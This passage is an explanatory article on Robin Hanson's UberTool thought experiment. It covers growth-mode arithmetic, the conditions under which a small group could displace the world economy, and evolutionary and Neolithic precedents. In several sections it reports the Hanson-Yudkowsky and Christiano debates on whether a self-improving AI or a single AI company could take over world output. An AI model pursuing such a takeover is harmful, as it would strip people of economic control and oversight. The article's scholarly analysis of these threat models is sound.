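# The UberTool scenario: could a small team with a head start in a general technology displace the rest of the economy?

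## The thought experiment and the arithmetic of a head start

The UberTool scenario is a thought experiment in economics in which a small group uses its own output to improve a general technology, keeps the technology private, and ends up producing most of what the world produces. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, proposed it in November 2008 on his blog, Overcoming Bias. It opened his argument with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky over whether a self-improving AI could take over the world in a similar way. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) reprints the exchange.

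The scenario applies to any technology general enough to matter in most industries, not just AI. Hanson's precedents were humans displacing chimpanzees, farmers displacing hunters, and industry displacing farming. In this sense, a group displaces the rest when its share of the world's population or output rises until everyone else's share is small, whether or not the others shrink in absolute terms.

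### UberTool Corp

Firms that make tools use tools to make them. Hanson begins there, in a post of 12 November 2008 called "Fund UberTool?". In his terms, one type of tool "aids" another when people use it to improve the other. Sometimes the aid runs in a circle. A machinist cuts engine parts on a lathe, the engine drives a mill that rolls better steel, and the steel goes into a better lathe. (That example is only an illustration. Hanson uses letters, with A aiding B, B aiding C, C aiding D, and D aiding A again.)

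Circles like this account for part of ordinary economic progress. When a circle is short and its tools aid each other strongly, they improve together unusually fast, which Hanson calls a storm of mutual improvement. These storms usually end quickly. Hanson counts at most three in human history with effects large and lasting enough to change the growth rate of the world economy.

He then asks the reader to imagine being a venture capitalist judging a business plan. UberTool Corp has found a set of tools that aid one another and wants to spend millions pushing them through such a storm. It may sell a few minor patents, but it will keep its main improvements to itself and use them to make its own toolmakers more productive. It plans to continue in private until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries at once. The payoff would be so large that even a tiny chance of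 success might justify the investment, so Hanson asks what would convince an investor that the chance is even that high.

The secrecy is odd for a business plan. A normal tool company earns its income from sales and learns from its customers what is wrong with the product. UberTool gives up nearly all of that income and all of that feedback, so it depends on its investors' millions until it ends the secrecy.

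Yudkowsky replied in the comments that the firm would have to do something on the scale of the invention of animal brains, human brains, farming or industry, and he thought farming set the bar too low. But if a plan really looked like a much bigger innovation than farming, he saw no reason why its effect should be smaller than farming's. He would also distrust an UberTool firm that talked about discounted cash flows, since people who believed they had such a tool would not behave that way.

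Hanson proposed Douglas Engelbart's computer laboratory of the 1960s as a real-world candidate and then, three days after the first post, restated the scenario in more general terms. *Friendly Teams* describes a case where "a small part of an old growth mode" takes over most of the world through "a head start on a new faster growth mode". This version replaces the business plan with growth rates, which makes calculation possible.

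### Growth modes

A growth mode is a long period in which the economy doubles at a roughly steady pace. Population serves as a proxy for the economy in the distant past, which left no economic records. Hanson had described three such modes for a general audience earlier in 2008, in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*. Our ancestors lived by hunting and gathering for roughly two million years, during which their number rose from about 10,000 to about 4 million. That 400-fold rise is between eight and nine doublings, or about one every quarter of a million years. Farming began about 10,000 years ago, and the farming population then doubled about every 900 years. Within the past few centuries, the doubling time of world output fell to nearly 15 years. The farming population therefore grew about 250 times as fast as the hunting population, and the industrial economy about 60 times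 as fast as the farming population. Each transition took less time than a single doubling under the old mode.

These figures rest on older statistical work. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Hanson (1998) fitted two models to 54 estimates of world output over two million years, most of them compiled by the economic historian Brad De Long. The first model adds several exponential curves together, so the fastest-growing curve is negligible at first and eventually dominates the total. The second combines the curves with a formula economists call constant elasticity of substitution (CES), which allows the transition from one growth mode to the next to be abrupt or gradual.

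| Growth mode | Doubling time, round figure | Sum of exponentials | CES model | Doublings in the era, as of 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 250,000 years | 230,000 years | 224,000 years | 9 |
| Farming | 900 years | 860 years | 909 years | 7 |
| Industry | 15 years | 15 years | 6.3 years | 10 |

The industrial figure is the least certain of the three. The simple sum gives 15 years only if it includes an extra mode, doubling every 58 years, that Hanson found hard to interpret. The CES model, which he preferred, gives 6.3 years, with the world still in the middle of a long transition from farming. Recent growth has been slower than both estimates. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy put world output at $74 trillion in 2019, double the figure from 19 years earlier.

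In the same post, Open Philanthropy favoured a rival reading of the whole record, in which there are no separate modes and the economy has simply grown faster as it has become larger. The evidence may be insufficient to decide between the two readings. In the Effective Altruism Forum thread *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, a commenter who had written one of the technical papers on the subject said the data were so bad that elaborate mathematics might add little to verbal debate.

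The UberTool scenario is less plausible under the rival reading, continuous acceleration. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) uses a simple version in which the growth rate of a self-contained economy is proportional to its size, so large countries pull away from small ones. A team that starts at a ten-millionth of the world's output would, with the same technology, grow at a ten-millionth of the world's rate. To outgrow the rest of the economy, it would need a different kind of method, which is what Hanson means by a new "mode".

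Such methods seem to be very rare. Hanson observed in a 1998 paper that parts of an economy often grow much faster than the whole, but almost always slow down as the size of the total economy begins to limit them. Very rarely, a fast-growing part keeps its speed and pulls the whole economy up to it. His later post *What Will Be Fifth Meta-Innovation?* partly supports the UberTool side. It counts at least four jumps in the rate of innovation itself, the earliest being natural selection, and argues that each jump was so short that one final key innovation probably set it off. This suggests that a single discovery can start a new mode of growth, but not that its discoverers can keep it to themselves.

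### Six conditions

Hanson asked what it would take to believe in UberTool but did not give a checklist. The closest he came was a post of 16 November listing fifteen factors that affect how much better the best competitor in a field is than the rest. Some of them, such as the number of competitors, apply to any race. The six conditions below are this reference's own. They are narrower than Hanson's factors and cover only what must hold for a small group to end up with most of world output.

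The tool has to keep speeding up its own improvement, so that the gains compound. The usual obstacle is diminishing returns, in which equal improvements to one part of a system yield less and less for the system as a whole. Hanson's example in IEEE Spectrum is the personal computer. Its power for a given price had doubled every couple of years, but the person typing on it noticed only a small improvement with each new machine. A tool can therefore improve very quickly without its makers getting much better at making tools.

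It also has to serve most industries (generality). Farming, mining, energy, communications, transport and construction each make up only a small percentage of a rich economy, so a revolution confined to any one of them can give its owners only a limited advantage over the rest of the economy. Hanson applied this even to radical nanotechnology, because it would mainly cut the cost of capital for manufacturing, which was less than 10 percent of American output. Labour was the exception, because about two-thirds of income in rich countries goes directly to wages, so a substitute for human work would affect nearly everything. Discussing the same question with the funder's staff some years later, Hanson used Google as an example. He held that better software had given the company a large advantage in its own industry but a small one relative to the world economy (Open Philanthropy, *A conversation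 with Professor Robin Hanson, April 20, 2016*, 2016).

The group must also be able to improve the tool without outside suppliers, users or feedback (self-sufficiency). Hanson doubted this more than anything else in the plan. He held that most of the gains in any technology come from the people who build and use it. In *Friendly Teams* he argued that most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones to be effective, and that the small ones usually come from a large community. This objection is weaker against UberTool because its developers use the tools themselves to make other tools, but that only tests the tools on toolmaking. When the firm enters shipping or farming, it will face shippers' and farmers' problems for the first time.

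The scenario requires exclusivity, meaning that others do not get the technology in time. They could get it through a leak, which here includes copying, hiring away staff, publication, theft, and independent discovery. Two of Hanson's fifteen factors concern leaks directly. One is whether competitors can see one another's efforts, which lets them copy the best, and the other is whether they share standards and design features, which makes copying easier. Secrecy does not prevent independent discovery. Exclusivity also conflicts with self-sufficiency, because the obvious way to get thousands of users is to sell the product, and rivals can then take it apart.

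To turn a design for a cheap factory into a real one, the group needs room to grow, meaning that it can acquire labour, land, energy and capital about as fast as its methods would let it use them. This is easy at the start, because a firm with a ten-millionth of world output can buy whatever it likes without moving prices. It becomes hard near the end, when another doubling means taking over a large part of all existing land and power plants, or building replacements for them.

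The last condition is rivalry, meaning that the group gains at other people's expense and not mainly through trade that benefits them too. Suppose UberTool sells farmers a better, cheaper tractor. It makes money, and the farmers grow more food with less work. If most of the benefit goes to buyers and suppliers, they grow along with the leader. Hanson's list calls this interdependence. When firms need inputs from each other, the winner's suppliers gain too. In the 2016 conversation, he gave this as a main reason for doubting a sudden AI takeover, which would require an AI that didn't need to trade or cooperate with anyone in any domain.

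### How many doublings

Let *L* be the leader's yearly output and *R* the yearly output of everyone else, growing at the steady rates *g*<sub>L</sub> and *g*<sub>R</sub>. Dividing one by the other gives

*L*(*t*) / *R*(*t*) = (*L*<sub>0</sub> / *R*<sub>0</sub>) × *e*<sup>(*g*<sub>L</sub> − *g*<sub>R</sub>)*t*</sup>

The ratio grows at the leader's growth rate minus everyone else's, so it stays constant if they all grow equally fast, however fast that is.

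Take a team that produces $10 million a year in a world that produces $100 trillion. The ratio starts at one to ten million, and the team produces half of world output when the ratio reaches one. Ten million is a little more than 2 multiplied by itself 23 times, so the ratio has to double about 23 times. If it doubles every month, that takes two years. If it doubles every year, it takes 23 years. (With the rest of the world doubling every 15 years, a team whose own output doubles yearly needs about 25 years, because the ratio grows slightly more slowly than the team does.)

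The team's share of world output would stay small for most of that time. In the monthly case, it passes 1 percent in the seventeenth month and 10 percent at about the twentieth. It reaches half a little over three months later, and 90 percent about three months after that.

The same curve appears in ordinary markets. Fisher and Pry (1971), in *A simple substitution model of technological change*, proposed that when a new product replaces an old one, the ratio between their market shares grows exponentially, and found that this fitted a wide variety of replacements remarkably well. Peterka (1977), in *Macrodynamics of Technological Change*, lists 17 of their cases with the time each took to go from 10 to 90 percent of its market. Synthetic rubber took 58 years to replace natural rubber to this extent, and the basic oxygen furnace took 10.5 years to replace the open-hearth furnace in steelmaking.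 Going from 10 to 90 percent means an 81-fold rise in the ratio, or 6.3 doublings, so the ratio in steelmaking doubled about every 20 months. At that pace UberTool's 23 doublings would take 38 years. Each of these replacements also took place within one market, and many producers could adopt the new technology at the same time, whereas UberTool would have to displace existing producers in most markets with no one else helping to build the plants.

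Hanson guessed that the next growth mode would be 60 to 250 times faster than the current one, a speed-up like the last two. He gave the resulting doubling time as between a week and a month, but dividing a 15-year doubling time by 60 and by 250 gives three months and three weeks. His shorter range fits the 6.3-year figure from the CES model. With doubling times of three weeks to three months, a team that alone had the new mode would need between a year and a half and six years to reach half of world output.

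This arithmetic assumes that nobody catches up. Suppose the ratio doubles monthly and rivals match the team's methods after four months. By then the ratio is 16 times what it was, and the team produces about $160 million a year, less than two millionths of world output. From then on the rivals grow as fast as the team does, so the ratio stops rising. To reach half of world output within the four-month lead, the team would need the ratio to double about every five days.

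A larger starting point helps a good deal, since every thousandfold increase in initial output saves ten doublings:

| Leader's output at the start | Doublings of the ratio to reach half of world output | Share of world output after a lead of four doublings |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million a year | 23 | 0.00016% |
| $1 billion a year | 17 | 0.016% |
| $100 billion a year | 10 | 1.6% |
| $1 trillion a year | 7 | 14% |

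Forethought does a similar sum for a single company with a monopoly on the most advanced AI, counting physical capital where the table counts output. The company begins with $1 trillion of capital against the rest of the world's $400 trillion and has nine months before others catch up. Nine monthly doublings would bring it to $512 trillion. Forethought's first estimate, however, was that capital would double about once a year at that stage, and nine months of that turns $1 trillion into $1.7 trillion. (A later note in the same piece calls faster doubling more plausible than it had first seemed.)

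All six conditions affect this calculation. Compounding, self-sufficiency and room to grow keep the leader's growth rate from falling back to everyone else's. Without rivalry, trade raises the others' growth rate. Generality limits the share of the economy the leader can reach. A tool that is useful only in industries making up a tenth of the economy can give its owner at most that tenth, however long it stays secret. Exclusivity determines the lead time, which is how long the leader has the technology before others match it.

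The value of a head start depends on how many doublings fit into it. Two years of secrecy cover less than a seventh of a doubling in an economy that doubles every 15 years, but 24 doublings if the ratio doubles every month. If growth speeds up while secrets take about as long to leak as before, each faster mode of growth gives its first mover a better chance. Hanson's *Outside View of Singularity*, a June 2008 post about why first movers seem to have gained less with each new mode, raises the possibility that a first mover's advantage instead lasts for a fixed fraction of a doubling time. Imitation would then speed up along with growth, and a team that could stay one doubling ahead of its rivals under the old mode would stay one doubling ahead under the new one, with 22 still to go.

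## Humans and chimpanzees

In the oldest of Hanson's precedents, chimpanzees never caught up with humans. The two lineages have shared Africa for millions of years, and chimpanzees still lack the abilities that let humans spread across the planet.

Yoo, Rhie and colleagues (2025), in *Complete sequencing of ape genomes*, date the split between the human and chimpanzee lineages to 5.5 to 6.3 million years ago. An earlier study of DNA that passes only from mother to child, *Improved Calibration of the Human Mitochondrial Clock Using Ancient Genomes*, gave 4.1 million years. That seems too recent, because researchers usually place a fossil from six or seven million years ago on the human side of the split. One possible explanation in the earlier study is that the two populations separated but kept interbreeding for a long time before the final split.

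More than eight billion humans now live spread across all the habitable continents. At most a few hundred thousand wild chimpanzees remain, in scattered forests and woodlands across equatorial Africa. They make up less than 0.01% of the two species' combined population, a degree of displacement that no firm could match.

The human population doubled only about nine times during the whole hunting era, reaching 4 million by its end. It has doubled another eleven times in the past 10,000 years, to 8 billion, so more than half of the doublings came with farming and industry, which had their own first movers. If there had always been a million chimpanzees, a number chosen only for illustration, human hunters starting from 10,000 would have needed about 1.7 million years to equal them. Chimpanzee numbers seem to have fallen mostly in the past century or so, as people cleared forests and hunted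 apes for meat.

For most of that history, humans grew without displacing chimpanzees. They moved into grassland, and later into Europe and Asia, where there were other humans but no chimpanzees.

### Neanderthals and Denisovans

Neanderthals lived in Europe and western Asia until about 40,000 years ago. Their relatives the Denisovans, whom researchers know mostly from DNA and a few fossils, lived further east. The mitochondrial study puts the split between Neanderthals and modern humans at about 389,000 years ago, with a plausible range of 295,000 to 498,000. An estimate that assumed an earlier split between humans and chimpanzees gave 550,000.

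These species are a closer analogy for UberTool's competitors than chimpanzees are. They made stone tools and hunted the same animals on the same ground, so they started with most of what modern humans had, but they still lost. Hanson notes in *History of Transition Inequality*, another of his 2008 posts, that later waves of migrants out of Africa seem to have almost completely displaced the earlier ones.

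The displacement was not quite complete, because the species interbred. People whose ancestors come from outside Africa carry roughly 2 percent Neanderthal DNA, and some peoples of Oceania carry several percent from Denisovans. Lice provided evidence of contact before ancient genomes did. *Genetic Analysis of Lice Supports Direct Contact between Modern and Archaic Humans* found two lineages of human lice that had diverged 1.18 million years ago, about ten times as long ago as the size of the louse population would predict. A likely reason is that one lineage lived on another human species for most of that time and then moved to ours through contact, which may or may not have been friendly.

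Interbreeding matters to the analogy because it could have spread the advantage of modern humans to Neanderthals. If the advantage lay in genes, Neanderthals could in principle have acquired it through mixed children, and if it lay in skills, by watching, but they still died out. Perhaps the advantage depended on many genes at once, or on growing up in a group that already had many skills, and one mixed child would bring little of either. Technology may also have had little to do with the outcome. Climate, disease and the Neanderthals' small numbers are rival explanations, and to the extent that they are right, the case is not a precedent for a takeover by better methods.

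### A few thousand ancestors

Hanson wrote that our ancestors passed through a few bottlenecks in which "at most a few thousand individuals" gave rise to everyone now alive. This makes the human case look even more like UberTool, because it suggests that the descendants of a small group took over the world.

The genetic evidence fits this only loosely. Geneticists estimate effective population size, the number of breeding individuals in an idealised, randomly mating population that would lose genetic variety as fast as the real one did. The actual population is usually much larger. The lice study cites an effective size for humans as low as 10,000, but this doesn't mean the whole species once numbered 10,000 people.

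The best-attested recent bottleneck did not affect everyone's ancestors either. *Indigenous Arabs are descendants of the earliest split from ancient Eurasian populations* reconstructed past population sizes from living people's genomes. The effective size of the ancestral populations of Bedouins, Persians, South Asians and Europeans reached its lowest point about 60,000 years ago, but African genomes showed a different pattern. *Dating genomic variants and shared ancestry in population-scale sequencing data* likewise found strong signs of shared ancestry among non-Africans 1,000 to 2,000 generations ago, and weaker signs among people of African ancestry. Its reconstruction also showed a much older bottleneck in everyone's ancestry, 60,000 to 80,000 generations ago. According to the study, this older bottleneck is probably an artifact of the method, which loses accuracy that far back.

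Modern humans may not descend from a single founding group. Cousins, Scally and Durbin (2025), in *A structured coalescent model reveals deep ancestral structure*, fitted a model in which the human ancestral population could split and rejoin. They concluded that two populations separated about 1.5 million years ago and merged about 300,000 years ago, with the larger contributing about 80 percent of the ancestry of all modern humans and the smaller 20 percent. The larger population went through a severe bottleneck just after the split. Most of our ancestry may well have run through a small group then, but this was long before modern humans existed, and a fifth of our ancestry was elsewhere. DNA from the smaller population survives mainly far from genes, which suggests that natural selection removed much of the rest as harmful. If selection treated Neanderthal DNA the same way, the 2 percent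 that remains today understates how much interbreeding there was.

Even a real bottleneck would not show that the survivors had a better technology. Groups grow and shrink by chance, and over enough time most family lines die out whatever their merits, which Hanson calls the natural genocide effect. His post also mentions that groups of about seventy people seem to have colonised Polynesia and the New World. Their descendants filled both regions because nobody else was there. A bottleneck would support the UberTool scenario only if the small group had an innovation that caused its descendants to replace other people's.

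### Brains, language and culture

The three main candidates for that innovation are larger brains, language, and cumulative culture. A human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's. In cumulative culture, each generation learns what earlier ones discovered and adds to it.

Brain size alone is a poor explanation for a sudden breakthrough, because brains grew over millions of years. Language looks more promising, though speech organs can't fully explain it. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), Hanson pointed out that human mouths control sounds more precisely than chimpanzees' do. But the AI researcher Richard Ngo observes in *Continuing the takeoffs debate* that parrots can easily form words and have nothing like a language.

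Hanson attributes the difference between humans and chimpanzees to culture. When many unusual traits appear within a short period, he argues, one of them probably caused most of the others, and cultural evolution is the standard candidate for that cause. Cultural evolution requires fairly modest abilities. A learner has to sit next to someone, watch, map the other person's movements onto their own, and control their hands well enough to repeat them. In his account, chimpanzees were not quite good enough at these things, while humans became somewhat better and at some point crossed a threshold beyond which skills accumulated.

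Such a threshold is plausible because a small improvement in imitation can greatly increase what a population knows. Ngo cites research by Lewis and Laland on how accurately skills pass from one individual to the next. If each learner has a 90 percent chance of copying a skill correctly, the skill lasts for about ten learners on average. At 95 percent it lasts for twenty, and at 99 percent for a hundred. Complicated skills gain more in each round of copying. A technique with ten steps survives a round about 35 percent of the time if learners have a 90 percent chance of getting each step right, and about 60 percent of the time if they have a 95 percent chance.

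A commenter on Ngo's post objects that skills differ in difficulty. Catching a fish is easier to teach than building a house, so as imitation improves, the number of skills a group can keep might rise gradually rather than suddenly. Ngo accepts that the argument is not conclusive, but thinks accurate imitation matters more when some skills are prerequisites for others.

Comparing living species may not settle which change came first. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope contrasts humans, who pass on what they learn, with other animals, whose learning is mostly lost when they die. A reply, *We don't understand what happened with culture enough*, points out that chihuahuas are more loyal and harmless than wolves, but that doesn't mean unusual loyalty in some ancestral chihuahua caused the two to diverge. Likewise, children's great capacity to absorb knowledge could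 be as much a result of culture as its cause.

### "Surprised by Brains"

Yudkowsky's conclusion was the opposite of Hanson's. In "Surprised by Brains", a post from 23 November 2008, he imagines two observers who have watched the universe up to the arrival of humans but have never seen intelligence, not even their own. The Believer thinks brains that talk to each other will design complex machines within centuries. The Skeptic knows that natural selection takes millions of years to produce such machines and is willing to consider that brains might be 50 percent faster.

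The Skeptic raises sensible objections. Brains have existed for hundreds of millions of years without doing anything of the kind. They also have no equivalent of ribosomes, the parts of a cell that build proteins, so the Skeptic asks how they would make anything. The Skeptic adds that if hominids can do it, chimpanzees, which share 95 percent of their genome, should be 95 percent as good at trading ideas. The Skeptic also invokes the economist David Ricardo's law of comparative advantage, by which two parties can gain from trade even if one of them is worse at everything.

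The Believer answers that explaining an idea to a chimpanzee would take more effort than the chimpanzee could repay. He can only guess why such a small biological difference matters so much. Learning might compound during childhood, or thought might have a critical threshold, so that adding one missing part greatly increases ability. Yudkowsky's point is that the Believer is right even though he can't explain why. Modest changes to the brain let one species dominate the planet, and no sensible extrapolation from the earlier record would have predicted it.

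Yudkowsky's dialogue works well as a warning against relying too much on past trends, but it is much weaker as a forecast. He chose a case in which the Believer wins, and one could write the same dialogue about many supposed breakthroughs that came to nothing.

Hanson replied in the comments that useful genetic information has no practical way to cross species boundaries. Once early humans had stumbled on the key changes to the brain, those changes could spread only as humans spread, and chimpanzees could not acquire them. Among humans, innovations also spread through imitation and communication, which has limited how much the first group to have one can gain. Hanson asked what barrier would stop future innovations from spreading this way. Yudkowsky thought the answer was obvious. Humans can't install improved brain algorithms, so they could no more adopt an artificial mind's improvements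 than chimpanzees could adopt human genes. Hanson then asked why one AI's discoveries would not soon spread to other AIs, which is a question about self-improving AI.

Both men think a small biological change had an enormous effect, but they differ over whether it could happen again. If the change mattered because it started cultural accumulation, every human group already has the benefits, and the next innovation will arise among people who are very good at copying. If it mattered because it crossed one of several thresholds in how minds work, a later group might cross another alone. Hanson told AI Impacts that evidence of a large difference in architecture between human and other primate brains could change his view, but that everything he had heard suggested they have the same parts in different proportions. This supports his view less than it may seem to, because a threshold that a species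 can cross with minor adjustments is also one that a small team might cross by accident.

### Was evolution even trying?

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, questioned the comparison in a 2018 post, "Takeoff speeds". *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes him as Hanson's successor on the gradualist side of the debate. He still gave a sudden AI takeoff about a one in three chance.

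He argues, in a passage Ngo quotes at length, that natural selection favored chimpanzees that were good at being chimpanzees, not ones that were good at technology, science or accumulating culture. Simple changes that would have made them far better at technology could therefore go unused for millions of years. Selection also acts mainly on individuals, who gain little from teaching the next generation, even though the group benefits from the knowledge. When the useful changes did come, for whatever reason, technological ability rose quickly because selection had not already been improving it. People developing a product, by contrast, deliberately try to make it more useful at every stage, so they should find the easy improvements early and progress more smoothly.

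Christiano also argues that this limits how much we can learn about intelligence from the human case. Suppose you think selection would have a one in four chance of producing a jump like this even if intelligence were an ordinary, smoothly improving technology. Then seeing the jump can multiply the odds that intelligence is unusual by at most four.

In the discussion published by Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Yudkowsky calls the reply an argument from ignorance, because it reasons that something else was going on last time, so we may go back to expecting smooth progress. He argues that natural selection did not add very many genes, yet humans gained a huge range of new abilities. A brain that evolved for chipping hand axes and outwitting other humans could also build a nuclear plant. He concludes that there must be small changes to a mind that open up many fields at once, whether or not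 anyone is looking for them. He concedes that progress should look at least somewhat different when developers aim at generality directly.

Ngo illustrates the disagreement with a thought experiment in which people breed monkeys for every sign of progress towards a technological civilisation. Christiano would expect the monkeys to get there much more gradually than our ancestors did. Ngo leans slightly towards disagreeing, because culture may be of little use to an animal until its other abilities are nearly human. He also doubts that human developers always pursue the right approach, and cites the long neglect of neural networks after Minsky and Papert criticised them in *Perceptrons*.

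Christiano's argument matters most to the UberTool scenario as a point about competitors. UberTool's rivals would be working on much the same problem as UberTool, whereas chimpanzees were not trying to build a technological civilisation. This makes it less likely that UberTool would find a large, easy improvement that everyone else had missed. Ngo's example shows that a leader can still find one, because a whole field can ignore a good idea for years. But once somebody shows that the idea works, the rest of the field can adopt it quickly, whereas chimpanzees could not copy humans in this way.

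### How the case meets the six conditions

| Condition | Humans against chimpanzees | Modern humans against other human species |
|---|---|---|
| Compounding | Yes, but slowly: one doubling in about 250,000 years | Unclear, since both sides had culture |
| Generality | Yes: the same abilities served in almost every habitat | Yes, though the rivals' abilities were nearly as broad |
| Self-sufficiency | Yes: humans needed no help from chimpanzees | Probably |
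| Exclusivity | Almost total | Partial: genes crossed, and skills may have |
| Room to grow | Yes, mostly on land without chimpanzees | Yes, but other humans already held much of the land |
| Rivalry | Weak until people began clearing the forests | Strong: the same prey on the same ground |

Exclusivity would be the hardest of these for a firm to reproduce. Humans could work in full view of chimpanzees because chimpanzees could not use what they saw, but a firm's rivals can read its patents and hire its engineers.

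The lack of trade was just as important. If chimpanzees had been able to trade with humans, they could have shared in human growth, as UberTool's suppliers would in its growth. Neanderthals might have had some trade with modern humans, but nothing suggests that it was enough to make them grow too.

Modern humans also had enough time for even a slight advantage to decide the outcome. Suppose they raised 1 percent more surviving children per generation than their neighbours, and that neither side learned anything from the other. The ratio between the two populations would double about every 70 generations, or roughly 2,000 years. Ten doublings would take modern humans from 3 percent of the combined population to 97 percent in about 20,000 years, too slowly for anyone alive to notice much change. The two lineages had been apart for several hundred thousand years. A firm with a two-year lead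 would have to double its ratio to the rest of the economy every ten weeks to make the same gain in share.

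## Farmers and hunter-gatherers

Farming began about 12,000 years ago in the Fertile Crescent, which runs from Israel and Syria through south-eastern Turkey to Iraq and western Iran. People in East Asia and sub-Saharan Africa started farming independently. *Modeling the European Neolithic expansion suggests predominant within-group mating* (LaPolice, Williams and Huber, 2025) reports that even within the Fertile Crescent, farming began in several places, among populations with different genetic origins. Hunter-gatherers in Anatolia, now part of Turkey, took up farming where they lived, and people of Anatolian descent later carried it into Europe.

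The spread of farming resembles the UberTool scenario more closely within a region than across the whole world. No small group ever had farming to itself, but for thousands of years farmers kept arriving in places where everybody else lived by hunting, fishing and gathering.

Hanson thought invading farmers had gained only moderately from their head start. In *History of Transition Inequality*, he estimated that they supplied about 20 to 50 percent of the later population in Europe, Africa and Bali, and that the rest descended from locals who copied the farmers fast enough to survive. When he wrote this in 2008, nobody had published a whole genome from an ancient human. The genomes published since suggest that his figure is much too low for most of Europe and for large parts of Africa.

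### The wave of advance

Farming could spread in two ways. Farmers could move into new land and raise their children there (demic diffusion), or hunter-gatherers could learn from farming neighbours (cultural diffusion). In the UberTool scenario, the first corresponds to the team displacing the rest of the economy, and the second to its technology leaking to others. Old grain and pottery show when farming reached a place, but often not whether the farmers descended from migrants or from local hunter-gatherers, so researchers looked for clues in how fast farming spread.

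The archaeologist Albert Ammerman and the geneticist Luca Cavalli-Sforza measured this speed in 1971 from radiocarbon dates for 53 early farming sites in Europe. They found that farming had advanced at about one kilometre a year. To explain the steady pace, they borrowed a model that the statistician Ronald Fisher had published in 1937 for the spread of an advantageous gene. At the edge of the farmed area, land is plentiful and families grow. Some of the children settle a short distance away, in no particular direction, and have large families of their own. Behind the edge the land fills up and growth stops. In the notation of Davison, Dolukhanov and colleagues, in *Environmental effects on the spread of the Neolithic*, the simplest version is

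∂*N*/∂*t* = *γN*(1 − *N*/*K*) + *ν*∇²*N*

Here *N* is the number of farmers per square kilometre, *K* is the highest density the land can feed, *γ* is the growth rate on empty land, and *ν* is the diffusion rate, which measures how quickly random moves spread people out. If everyone moves a distance *λ* in a random direction every *τ* years, *ν* equals *λ*²/(4*τ*).

The speed depends on the thin population just ahead of the front, where *N*/*K* is close to zero. Suppose that population falls off with distance as *e*<sup>−*kx*</sup>. Putting this into the equation gives a speed of *γ*/*k* + *νk*, which is smallest when *k* is the square root of *γ*/*ν*. A population that starts in a limited area settles at this minimum speed:

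*U* = 2√(*γν*)

Pinhasi, Fort and Ammerman (2005), in *Tracing the Origin and Spread of Agriculture in Europe*, took values for these quantities from anthropological studies and records of population growth. Populations on new land grew 2.9 to 3.5 percent a year, a generation lasted 29 to 35 years, and the average squared distance people moved in a generation was 900 to 2,200 square kilometres. The midpoint of that last range corresponds to a typical move of about 40 kilometres. The midpoints of all three ranges give a diffusion rate of 1,550/(4 × 32), or about 12 square kilometres a year, and a speed of 2 × √(0.032 × 12.1), or about 1.2 kilometres a year.

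This is slightly too fast, because in the simple formula people move away as soon as they are born. Dividing by 1 + *γT*/2, where *T* is the length of a generation, accounts for the years children spend with their parents and lowers the speed to about 0.8 kilometres a year. Over the full ranges, the corrected model predicts 0.6 to 1.1 kilometres a year. Pinhasi and his co-authors measured 0.6 to 1.3 from 735 sites. The agreement is good for a model whose inputs are independent of the sites' dates.

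At 3.2 percent a year, the farmers at the edge doubled their numbers every 22 years, about 40 times as fast as in the farming era as a whole, when doubling took 900 years. They could grow so quickly only because the land in front of them was empty or sparsely populated. Once a front moves at a steady speed, the area behind it grows with the square of time rather than exponentially. A circle of farmland whose radius grows by one kilometre a year reaches a radius of 1,000 kilometres after 1,000 years. Its area then takes 414 years to double, 586 to double again, and 828 to double a third time. UberTool would face a similar limit if it could double a factory's output in a month but had to wait years for each new site.

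### What speed cannot show

Farming spread faster than the European average along some rivers and coasts. Davison and colleagues give speeds of 4 to 6 kilometres a year along the Danube and Rhine and about 10 along the Mediterranean coast. Because speed is proportional to the square root of the diffusion rate, random wandering could explain these figures only if the diffusion rate there were 16 to 100 times higher than elsewhere. Davison and colleagues thought this implausible and added a tendency to travel along rivers and coasts to their model.

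Elsewhere farming spread unusually slowly, and Fort (2015), in *Demic and cultural diffusion propagated the Neolithic transition*, tried to infer the reason from the speed alone. He mapped the speed using dates from 918 sites. He calculated that farming should advance at 0.68 to 1.48 kilometres a year when farmers migrate, and at 0.03 to 0.66 when it spreads only through learning. He concluded that locals had learned farming in northern Europe, the Alps and the area west of the Black Sea, where it spread slowly. For southern Africa, *Cultural Diffusion Was the Main Driving Mechanism of the Neolithic Transition* estimated a much faster spread, at 1.4 to 3.3 kilometres a year, and also attributed it mainly to learning, which it argued had added to the speed of migration.

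Both conclusions depend heavily on the models. When LaPolice and his co-authors simulated individual farmers and hunter-gatherers moving about a map, realistic amounts of learning barely changed how fast farming spread. Only very high rates of learning changed the speed, and those rates would have left Europe with hardly any farmer ancestry. Direct evidence from Danish skeletons has since contradicted Fort's conclusion for part of northern Europe.

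### Who the later farmers descended from

Hanson's range was reasonable for its time. Geneticists had been trying to infer ancient migrations from the DNA of living people. Pinhasi and his co-authors list estimates of farmer ancestry in Europe from about 20 percent to between 50 and 65 percent, depending on which DNA the geneticists studied and what model they used. Researchers can avoid much of this difficulty by using ancient skeletons to compare people from before and after farming arrived.

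In Britain, farmers almost completely replaced hunter-gatherers. *Ancient genomes indicate population replacement in Early Neolithic Britain* (Brace, Diekmann and colleagues, 2019) compared six hunter-gatherers with 67 people from the farming period that followed. On average, about 74 percent of the farmers' ancestry came from early farmers around the Aegean, and none of them had less than 56 percent. These figures understate the replacement, because the farmers had already mixed with hunter-gatherers on the continent before reaching Britain. They carried only about 10 percent more hunter-gatherer ancestry than early farmers in Iberia, and some of that extra share was probably continental too. Brace and colleagues found clear signs of recent mixing with local hunter-gatherers only in western Scotland. Farmers reached Britain by about 3975 to 3722 BC and appeared in every region studied within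 four centuries.

*100 ancient genomes show repeated population turnovers in Neolithic Denmark* (Allentoft, Sikora and colleagues, 2024) reports that one population of hunter-gatherers lived in Denmark for more than 4,000 years, through several changes in tools, with no detectable immigration. About 5,900 years ago, ancestry, diet and vegetation all changed abruptly. The new farmers had 10 to 35 percent hunter-gatherer ancestry, but most of it came from outside Denmark. Only some of the farmers had any ancestry from the Danish hunter-gatherers, and it made up less than about 10 percent.

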